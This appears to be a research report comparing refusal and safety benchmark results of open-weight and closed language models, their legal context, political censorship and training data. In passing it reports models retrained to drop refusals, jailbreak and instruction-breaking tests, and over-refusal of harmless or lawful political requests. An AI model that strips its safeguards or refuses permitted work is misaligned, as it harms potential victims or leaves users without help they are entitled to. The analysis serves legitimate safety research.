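The average also includes personal data and two categories on self-harm. gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories, tied in one and did worse in one. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b also had a higher average than o4-mini.

OpenAI could therefore release a model's weights without making it more compliant. gpt-oss-120b also did better in all four hate and sexual content categories, which suggests that open-weight models need not be more willing to produce such content.

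The test has no separate scores for cybercrime, fraud or misinformation. Fraud probably belongs mainly under non-violent illicit requests, the category where all the models did worst. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI grouped disinformation with abuse and hate. In that category, gpt-oss-120b scored 99.3%, and gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini both scored 98.2%.

OpenAI wrote the policies, trained the models and designed the test, so an outside test might find a different gap. These scores also measure unsafe content rather than refusals, so a model could score well by giving safe, partial answers that another benchmark would count as ambiguous.

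OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models together under the same policies, so comparing them also gives an estimate of the effect of size. The larger model averaged 3.4 points higher, and the gap reached 10 points on sexual content involving minors. Differences of a few points between a large closed model and a small open-weight one could therefore come from size alone.

Two closed models from one company can differ far more than that. In Mittal's study, o4-mini's refusal rate was 27 points higher than GPT-4.1's. Some of this difference may come from the test, because Mittal reached both models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted a request as a refusal if Azure's filter blocked it. o4-mini also refused nearly all of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so much of its apparent strictness may be over-refusal.

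### Gemma, Gemini and Qwen

Whether Google's open-weight Gemma looks safer than its closed Gemini models depends on which Gemini it is compared with. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma 7B complied with 18% of requests, 15 percentage points less than Gemini Pro but 11 more than Gemini 1.5. Google released Gemma between those two models, when its closed models were becoming much stricter.

Google also made Gemma 7B small enough to run on a personal computer, while the Gemini models run in data centres. Because SORRY-Bench counts useless replies as refusals, some of Gemma's apparent caution could be a lack of ability due to its smaller size.

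Later results don't settle the question. MLCommons graded Gemma 2 9B above Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, but Gemma 3 had the lowest score in the Anti-Defamation League's study, which didn't test any Gemini model. To isolate the effect of releasing the weights, Google would need to train a Gemma and a Gemini of similar size at about the same time, and researchers would need to test both without service filters.

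In a more recent pair of models, both from Alibaba, the closed one seems to have a modest advantage. On AIR-Bench, the closed Qwen3.6-max-preview scored 0.17 higher than the open-weight Qwen3 235B in System & Operational Risks, 0.06 higher in both Societal Risks and Legal & Rights-Related Risks, and 0.01 higher in Content Safety.

But the open-weight score comes from the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and the closed score from May 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai kept releasing weights throughout that period, and their scores in System & Operational Risks rose by far more than 0.17, so we can infer almost nothing from Alibaba's increase about the effect of closing the model. A fair comparison would use an open Qwen model from the same generation as Qwen3.6-max-preview.

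Alibaba's closed model also wasn't strict about everything, since it answered nearly all the hazardous virology questions.

### Should deployers choose the safeguards?

Mistral argues that the businesses using its models should decide which safeguards they need. In July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute ranked it last among nine companies on safety, Mistral said the institute's approach penalizes open-source work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral's statement that enterprises can retrain its open-weight models and "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". Mistral also said it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

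This fits the principles at the start of Mistral's usage policy, which call for technology to be "as neutral as possible" and for users to choose their own controls. Mistral's models may therefore reflect the policy's general philosophy more than its list of bans.

The argument has some merit. A security company may need a model that writes attack code, while a school needs one that refuses to. Strict default refusals can get in the way of the security company and still be too weak for the school. Added controls can also work. In MLCommons' tests, a filter raised the grades of two Mistral models.

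Nothing forces a person who downloads the weights to add controls, and the people whose use most needs them are the least likely to add them. A scammer has no reason to install a filter, whereas a bank probably will because it has customers and a reputation to protect.

Refusals built into the model do apply to those people, but skilled users can remove these refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that OpenAI could not add protections or withdraw access afterwards. In an experiment, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests and described the approach as highly effective.

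This weakens the case for default refusals but doesn't defeat it. Retraining takes some skill and computing power, though one skilled person can do it and share the result with others. Refusals would still stop people who don't know how to find or run an altered copy. Even a small obstacle might deter someone who wants a few convincing scam letters.

Many businesses rely on standing instructions that tell a model what it may discuss, and these may also work less well on open-weight models. In one OpenAI test, users tried to make models break such instructions. The closed o4-mini followed them 92% of the time, compared with 78% for gpt-oss-120b and 64% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI says developers can retrain the gpt-oss models to resist better, but a small business may not have the staff to do it.

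Mistral's complaint that safety scores penalize openness is less persuasive. The gpt-oss models have public weights and still did well on OpenAI's tests. A company can retrain them if their defaults are too strict. Mistral could likewise train its models to refuse obvious fraud and disinformation while letting customers change that. Its low scores therefore mostly result from its choice of defaults, unless the law requires it to choose differently.

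## Do the differences follow the law where the developer is based?

For most kinds of harm, the differences don't follow the law where the developer is based. In May 2026, Chinese and American developers had almost the same average score on AIR-Bench, and scores varied far more between companies under the same law than between the two countries. The exception is political speech about China. Chinese models refuse many lawful political requests that other models accept, and DeepSeek R1 avoids such subjects even when it runs on a user's own computer.

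If national law explained the gap between open-weight and closed models, models from the same country should behave alike and be strictest about content that only that country's rules single out.

### What Chinese law requires

China comes closest to requiring refusals by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's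 *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that has applied since November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks. Eight of them, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods, come under "socialist core values". Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover business violations, individual rights such as privacy and reputation, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

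The list doesn't name fraud, hacking or weapons, though a catch-all item covers anything that other laws prohibit. Chinese law therefore gives developers a much more explicit reason to train models to refuse requests for pornography or separatist content than requests for phishing emails.

At least 90% of a sample of the model's replies must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and it must answer everything else. A reference appendix specifies a test with at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. The second group includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refused to discuss China at all would fail.

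Standards with the GB/T prefix are formally recommendations, but they become binding in practice when regulators rely on them, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The English translators of GB/T 45654 doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

These duties apply to companies that offer the public a service through a chat page or a programming interface. Posting weights online isn't a service in that sense. But the standard tests what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by only filtering its service. It also has to train the model, and that training remains in any weights it publishes.

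### What EU and US law require

European and American rules set no refusal rate. The table lists the ones most likely to affect refusals.

| Rule | What it requires | Where the duty falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The model, including published weights |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Testing, including adversarial testing, and steps to reduce serious risks | The model, including published weights |
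| EU ban on "nudification" apps, from December 2026 | No apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent | Mainly the app or service |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Developers of the largest models, open-weight or closed |
| California's SB 243 | Safeguards on suicide and on sexual content for minors | Companion chatbot services |
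| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | No systems intended to encourage crime or self-harm | Developers and deployers |

The AI Act partly exempts models released under a free and open-source licence. Their developers can skip most of the technical documentation but still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

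Training a model to refuse is one way to reduce serious risks, but the Act leaves the method to the developer. It also applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Mistral have the same duties there, so the Act can't easily explain why their models behave so differently.

The nudification ban came too late to affect any of the benchmark scores discussed here, and it concerns images, while all three main benchmarks mostly test text. The American laws also don't explain differences in refusals of fraud or hacking well. SB 53 concerns how companies manage catastrophic risks. The Texas law depends on intent, so a general-purpose model that sometimes writes a scam letter probably doesn't violate it.

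### Spreads within and between countries

This table groups the AIR-Bench averages for May 2026, which the Future of Life Institute published, by the developer's home.

| Home | Developers | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| United States | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| European Union | Mistral | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

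The Chinese and American ranges overlap almost completely. The two countries' averages differ by 0.03, while the highest and lowest scores within each country differ by 0.16. Country accounts for about 4% of the variance among the seven Chinese and American scores. Some of the published averages don't match their domain scores, but recalculating them from the domain scores brings the two countries to within about 0.01 of each other.

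Adding Mistral as a third jurisdiction raises the share of variance that country accounts for from 4% to 85%. This increase is not strong evidence for a legal explanation, because it comes from having only one European company. With no variation within the European group, the calculation attributes everything unusual about Mistral to European law.

xAI shows how misleading that can be. In November 2025, Grok 4's four domain scores averaged 0.41, almost the same as Mistral's published average six months later. If xAI had been the only American company in the index, American law would have seemed to produce very compliant models. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same country, averaged 0.93.

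Mistral's history also counts against a legal explanation. Its models were already among the most compliant on SORRY-Bench in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The Act adds safety duties, so it seems unlikely to have made Mistral's models more compliant. European law would be a serious explanation only if several other European developers showed the same pattern.

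The timing of the Chinese standard is only weak evidence that it raised developers' scores. It took effect two days before the Future of Life Institute collected its November 2025 scores. By the following May, DeepSeek's average across the four domains had risen from 0.48 to 0.79 and Z.ai's from 0.55 to 0.95. But xAI's also rose, from 0.41 to 0.79, without any comparable American requirement. The Chinese standard also wasn't entirely new, because it was based on a technical document from February 2024.

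Refusals in biology vary just as much within countries. Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench leaderboard shows overall refusal rates from 0% for DeepSeek R1 to 95% for Kimi K2.6 among Chinese models, and from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 91% for Claude Opus 4.7 among American ones. Chinese law can hardly explain both DeepSeek R1's refusal rate and Kimi K2.6's.

Labels on AI-generated text illustrate what a strong legal effect could look like. The Future of Life Institute credits all three Chinese companies in its index with labelling such text, but only Google among the six others. The Institute inferred the Chinese companies' labelling from a Chinese national standard that requires it, and didn't check each company's output. Still, a clear and specific duty should produce this kind of uniformity, and the AIR-Bench scores show nothing like it.

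### Categories that only one jurisdiction names

A country's models could be ordinary on average but unusually strict about the harms their own country's law singles out. AIR-Bench is well suited to checking this because its categories come partly from government rules. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared models' refusals with the rules of each jurisdiction.

| Rules | AIR-Bench categories covered | Where refusals were weak |
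|---|---:|---|
| EU AI Act | 23 | Professional advice, for every model; the Claude 3 models averaged only about 71% across the 11 high-risk or unacceptable categories |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 20 | Privacy, misrepresentation, automated decisions, unsafe autonomous systems and professional advice, for most models |
| Chinese AI rules | 23 | Adult and erotic content, defamation and celebrating suffering, in addition to weaknesses like those above |

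No model refused reliably across all the categories in any of the three sets of rules, but this doesn't mean that every model was illegal. For instance, the AI Act treats automated decisions about people's credit as high-risk, but it mainly regulates how companies build and use such systems and doesn't require a general chatbot to refuse every question about a loan. President Trump also revoked the American executive order in January 2025.

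The case studies test whether models satisfy each set of rules, but they don't compare how well Chinese and American models fit Chinese rules. "Disrupting social order" is the best category for that comparison because it appears in Chinese rules and in no other policy or regulation that Zeng and colleagues examined. As with OpenAI's military rule, one could use the released grades to correct for differences in overall strictness. Privacy would be a good baseline because all three jurisdictions name it. If Chinese models refused social-order requests 30 points more often than other models, and privacy requests 25 points more often, the estimated legal effect would be 5 points.

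Pornography could provide a second test, because the Chinese standard names it as a risk while American developers disagree about erotica for adults. If the law drives refusals, Chinese models should refuse erotica more consistently than American ones. The AIR-Bench domain scores are too broad to show whether they do.

### Political requests about China

Studies of political censorship test this more directly. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the other five refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time.

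The two groups of models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution doesn't explain the difference well. Chinese-language training data may contribute, but the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was much larger than any single model's gap between Chinese and English.

ChatGLM, one of the four Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect and had the lowest refusal rate of the four, at 10%. This fits a legal explanation, but one model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness.

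Comparisons between groups of models are fragile here too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on political requests and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference between the Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for the others. But assigning the country labels at random would produce a result at least that large 24% of the time, and the 18-point figure fell to −1 when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

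Liu and colleagues' second experiment is much more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote lawful, peaceful political requests in sets of three that were identical except for the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models explicitly refused the requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
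|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused to help and pointed the user towards official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of the organising requests even when the purpose was to support the government. This pattern fits China's rules, which single out services capable of "social mobilization", better than it fits a simple ban on criticism.

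But the refusals go further than the law seems to require. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without mobilising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone. The fourth refused some of the classification tasks. The models could recognise such criticism but still refused many of the requests, perhaps because their developers considered it safer to refuse too much than too little.

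The American models' results complicate a purely legal explanation, because these models also refused more often when a request was set in China, by 23 points compared with 62 for the Chinese models. Chinese law is unlikely to have caused the American increase. American models may have learned that organising in China can put people in danger. Liu and colleagues say that their experiment can't show whether regulation caused the Chinese models' pattern.

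The study doesn't measure a gap between open-weight and closed models either. Its open-weight group contains only two small models, while DeepSeek and Kimi, which also have public weights, are in the Chinese group.

### Chinese models outside their home services

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek R1 still refused political prompts when run from downloaded weights, so the refusals did not come only from filters on Chinese services. The researchers first removed any prompt that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3 treated as harmful, then kept those on which R1 gave a censored reply, about 10,030 in all. The first step mattered because o3-mini had also refused about 83% of the prompts in an earlier collection on sensitive Chinese topics, many of which were dangerous requests in a Chinese setting.

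Only 2.7% of those replies were explicit refusals. The other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China, which R1 gave without its usual written reasoning. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. A test that counted only refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship. The researchers selected the 10,030 prompts because they triggered censorship, so the results don't show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

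*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes additional filters in DeepSeek's own app, which run on the company's servers and interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive topics. R1 therefore has political restrictions in both its weights and its service, although the law applies only to the service. Other groups have since retrained or edited the public weights so that the model answers questions on these topics.

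Businesses that build on Chinese models may struggle to remove the official political guidance embedded in them, as developers did in tests reported in *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The agency also warns that Europeans could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing where it came from, and that the AI Act's current provisions do not close this gap.

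CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. One would expect this from a company mainly concerned with Chinese regulators and users.

Liu and colleagues found that the models avoided requests without openly refusing them more often in Chinese than in English. They redirected users or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of political replies in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. The difference between requests set in China and those set abroad was also 42 points smaller in Chinese. CAISI measured censorship more broadly, while Liu and colleagues tested requests for practical help, so both results can be right.

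Russian models show a stronger home-language effect than Chinese ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures most often in Russian, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of these refusals occurred because the model didn't recognise the person, so not all of them are evidence of censorship.

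Political refusals can also occur in ordinary work, though rarely. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08%) by eight Chinese open-weight models to answer financial questions. No model from outside China refused any. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Even when a model has no recorded refusals, its developer's own service may filter requests that another provider would let through.

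### Censorship that looks like safety

These political restrictions can make Chinese models look safer on misinformation than they are. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests for propaganda, found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests were violently suppressed. Because these claims are true, a model that refuses to write about them is avoiding the topic rather than detecting a falsehood.

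Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political subject; their compliance dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless political requests (70%). The researchers conclude that censorship partly explains the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. A model can therefore refuse to write a true account of Tiananmen and still repeat official falsehoods. Those refusals would raise its score on a misinformation benchmark with many requests about Chinese politics, so the gap between open-weight and closed models would look smaller than it is for other kinds of disinformation.

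## Do the differences come from what the models were trained on?

Training data affects what a model refuses, but there isn't enough public evidence to show that it explains the gap between open-weight and closed models. Closed developers and most open-weight developers don't publish the examples they use to teach their models to refuse. The best clue comes from two open-weight models with the same early training but different post-training. On the same harmful requests, one never complied and the other complied 16% of the time.

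### Unwilling or unable

Models learn to refuse from examples during post-training, so a model trained on thousands of refusals of racist requests but very few refusals to write scam letters might refuse scam requests less reliably.

Developers can also limit what a model learns during pretraining, the earlier stage when it learns to predict text. If they remove documents about dangerous viruses from the training data, the model may not know enough to help someone who asks about those viruses, even if it tries to.

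Refusal benchmarks can fail to separate models that won't help from models that don't know how. Suppose someone asks a model for help with a dangerous virus, and it tries to answer but gives only vague textbook biology. SORRY-Bench would count this as a refusal and HarmBench as compliance, while AIR-Bench would probably give it half a point. A judge model that knows little virology might also mistake a confident but wrong answer for real help, and then even SORRY-Bench would count it as compliance.

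One way to tell whether a model is unwilling to answer or lacks the knowledge is to train the refusals out of it and test it again. If its answers are now accurate, it had been unwilling, but if they are still poor, it probably never learned the subject.

### Self-harm and fraud in earlier test sets

In the ten earlier test sets that Xie and colleagues sorted, self-harm requests were about a third as common as fraud requests. If developers trained their models on similar collections, the training would include about three times as many examples of refusing fraud requests as of refusing self-harm requests.

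This is only indirect evidence, because researchers built those datasets to test models, and developers may train on a very different mix. The test and training data are probably somewhat connected, since a developer that checks its models against public tests will notice failures on common topics first and add examples to fix them. But nobody can work out the size of that effect from the tests alone.

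If the models' safety training followed the test sets, they should handle fraud better than self-harm. Results from OpenAI suggest that any such effect is weak, at least for its own models. In the harder of its safety tests, gpt-oss-120b gave safe replies 95% and 91% of the time in the two self-harm categories, but only 69% of the time in the category that probably includes fraud. The closed o4-mini was also much safer on self-harm than in that category.

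OpenAI may train on a different mix of examples, or the number of examples may matter less than how easy a request is to recognise. A request for suicide methods rarely looks like any other kind of request, so it is easier to recognise than a request for a scam letter.

### What public safety data contain

A few developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models, so the safety examples can be counted more directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3, its earlier post-training project. These prompts, drawn from the CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak collections, supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples (4%) in the first stage of post-training for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

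WildGuardMix includes many harmless prompts, and CoCoNot covers several reasons for declining a request besides safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a CoCoNot pool in which only 2,596 of 6,526 prompts raise safety concerns. Many of the rest are incomplete requests or treat the model as if it were human.

WildGuardMix has the most useful breakdown by harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorts the dataset's artificially generated harmful prompts into 13 named categories. The table adds together the direct and disguised requests in the categories closest to the harms compared here.

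| Category in WildGuardMix | Training examples | Share of the 13 categories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Social stereotypes and discrimination | 6,343 | 18% |
| False or misleading information | 4,084 | 12% |
| Toxic language and hate speech | 3,020 | 9% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 2,280 | 6% |
| Sexual content | 2,156 | 6% |
| Mental health and over-reliance crises | 1,813 | 5% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,599 | 5% |

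The collection has four times as many examples of stereotypes as of cyberattacks, and it has no category for weapons. Some weapons requests may be under violence or among the 7,653 examples of "other harms", but a developer relying on the collection couldn't easily tell how well it covered them.

These counts match some of the benchmark results. Models refuse hate speech more consistently than most other harms, and hate and stereotypes are well covered here. But false information has the second-highest count, and several models write it readily on request. Hate is also easier to recognise, which could by itself explain why models refuse it more consistently.

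A count of prompts doesn't show how many refusals a model learned from. Rao and colleagues made WildGuardMix to train a filter, not a chatbot. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the Allen Institute kept the WildGuardMix prompts but had DeepSeek R1 write new replies. R1 scored poorly on AIR-Bench, so some of those replies may have complied with harmful requests.

The amount of training matters too. When the Allen Institute extended the last stage of post-training for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, making more passes over the same examples, the model's overall safety score rose from 69 to 84. Two developers could therefore train on identical examples and end up with models that refuse quite differently.

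### Experiments that change the safety data

The most direct experiment would be to remove every cyberattack example from a public training set, retrain the model, and compare its refusal rates before and after. If it refused cyberattack requests 30 percentage points less often but other harmful requests only 5 points less often, the number of examples in a category would clearly matter. If refusals fell by the same amount in every category, the model would seem to have learned a general habit of refusing.

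Most of the available experiments don't vary the kind of harm in the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak data, varied how many safety examples a model was trained on and whether they were direct or disguised, harmful or harmless. Adding 2,000 examples, or about 150 for each of 13 kinds of harm if spread evenly, made the model noticeably safer. This suggests that refusal can generalize from a modest number of examples, but the experiments didn't test whether it carries over from one kind of harm to another.

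Models trained only on the harmful examples also began to refuse harmless requests. Developers therefore need examples of when to help. A shortage of those could raise a model's score on a refusal benchmark while making the model worse.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its researchers removed everything derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal from a public Olmo 3 training set, and trained on their own safety data instead. Almost every short request in that safety data led to a refusal, so they added short harmless requests. Otherwise, a model could have learned to refuse short requests instead of harmful ones, and many benchmark requests are short.

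Examples outside the safety data may matter as well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) trained several small models on SafeTulu, a filtered version of the Tülu data. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, one automated attack succeeded 37% of the time after training on the filtered data, compared with 48% after training on the original. Removing examples at random didn't help, so the improvement depended on which examples were removed. Counting refusals in each category would therefore miss part of what shapes a model's behaviour.

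Editing the training data and retraining the model can provide much stronger evidence than counting. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo 3 in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, though their main subject was mathematics. Olmo 3 solves more problems when its answer starts with "Okay", which opens most of the worked solutions in one part of its training data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that part and retrained the model. When they started its answers with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37% of the problems in one test, up from 2%.

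The same approach could test whether fraud examples teach a model to refuse fraud. The researchers' own work on refusals was only correlational. They found that the first few words of a reply strongly affect whether Olmo 3 goes on to refuse, even before post-training. Some of a model's tendency to refuse may therefore come from text it saw before post-training.

### Filtering biology out of pretraining

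O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that removing text about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data can keep a model from learning that subject without harming its other abilities. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on the same collection with documents related to biological threats removed.

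The filter flagged documents that contained at least two words or phrases from a list of technical terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the final stage, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed from 9% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

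The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version.

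This ignorance was hard to reverse. Further training can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models.

That still isn't much training for someone with the right equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which use relatively harmless information, cost more than $200,000 to make.

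The filter can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A separate safeguard added after pretraining blocked this, but none of the defences tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. A filtered model with access to a search engine could therefore be much more useful to an attacker than the same model offline.

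O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so their experiment can't show how filtering affects refusal rates. Filtering might not change them, because a chatbot built on a filtered model could still attempt every dangerous biology question and get the answers wrong. On the virology test discussed earlier, which seems to count attempts, that chatbot would look as compliant as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

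Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behavior. When other researchers removed toxic or harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models pretrained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can be abusive or try to help a criminal without precise knowledge.

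If they are right, pretraining filters could explain some differences in how much useful help models give with biological weapons, and perhaps with chemical weapons or advanced hacking. The filters are a poor explanation for differences in fraud, hate or misinformation. For example, any model that can write a good business email has most of what it needs to write a scam letter.

### OpenAI's filter in gpt-oss

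OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to refuse and also removed harmful material, especially on biological threats, from their pretraining data. To do this, it reused the CBRN filters it had made for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

A weak answer from gpt-oss about a dangerous virus could therefore reflect the filter, the refusal training or both. OpenAI's tests help only a little in telling them apart. When OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing and let them search the web, they seemed able to gather information on all five stages of creating a biological threat. But OpenAI judged that even its most heavily retrained version fell short of its threshold for high biological risk.

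The filter evidently didn't prevent gpt-oss from working with the subject, but some of the information may have come from the web. To measure the effect of the filter alone, OpenAI would need to train the same model on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their model.

GPT-4o is closed and gpt-oss is open-weight, but they share a filter, so that filter can't explain much of any difference between them. Across the industry, developers of both closed and open-weight models have mentioned removing harmful text from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them, but no developer on their list has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results.

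### An audit of 21 open-weight models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared two kinds of mistake in 21 open-weight models: refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones. They collected more than 7 million replies on four tests and used other language models to judge them. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains about 80,000 harmless requests that look suspicious and 655 harmful ones.

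| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B, distilled | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The first two rows are the most informative because the models share their pretraining and size. DeepSeek made its distilled 32B model by training Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 on answers from the much larger R1. Pretraining data therefore can't account for the 16-point difference in compliance, and nearly all of it must come from what DeepSeek and Alibaba did after pretraining.

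This is good evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't show that a lack of refusal examples caused DeepSeek's result. Training on R1's answers could have taught the model to help with harmful requests, or a large amount of training on reasoning could have made it less cautious.

Across all the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation would be negative if models differed only in their general level of caution. Qwen2.5 32B made almost no mistakes of either kind, so a developer can apparently teach a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This is what one would expect if good training examples matter.

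The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38. This is still weak, and with so few models it could be due to chance, but it is more compatible with a general tendency towards caution than a near-zero correlation is.

Al Hasan and Biswas also concluded that behaviour varied less within model families than between them, and attributed this to each developer's post-training. Their statistical test compared three generations of Llama with three of Qwen. The differences weren't significant at the usual 0.05 level, either for refusing harmless requests (p = 0.07) or for complying with harmful ones (p = 0.14). With only six models, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

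The families also changed more between generations than that conclusion suggests. On ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 7% to 17% and then fell to 9% over the three generations. That 10-point rise is larger than the 8-point difference between the Llama and Qwen averages. All six models complied with harmful prompts between 0.01% and 0.11% of the time, so there was hardly any difference to explain.

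Even a clear family pattern wouldn't prove that post-training explains the differences. Models from one developer usually share pretraining data, design and staff as well as post-training methods. The comparison of Qwen with the distilled DeepSeek model is more convincing because it holds the pretraining constant.

### Uneven protection for different groups

The audit's most direct evidence about gaps in training data comes from how models handled hateful requests about different groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models protected racial and religious groups well but complied more often with requests to attack disabled people. They suggest that safety datasets contain too few examples about disability, though they say they can't verify this from the models' behaviour.

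Most of that pattern comes from one model. The table shows average compliance with hateful prompts about five groups, calculated from the rates Al Hasan and Biswas published for each model.

| Group | All models | Without Airavata |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with mental disabilities | 0.75% | 0.36% |
| People with physical disabilities | 0.45% | 0.28% |
| Women | 0.65% | 0.47% |
| Jewish people | 0.54% | 0.39% |
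| Muslims | 0.41% | 0.24% |

Without Airavata, the models complied slightly less often with prompts attacking disabled people than with prompts attacking women or Jewish people. The rates are also so low that the choice of judge could change the order of the groups. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other.

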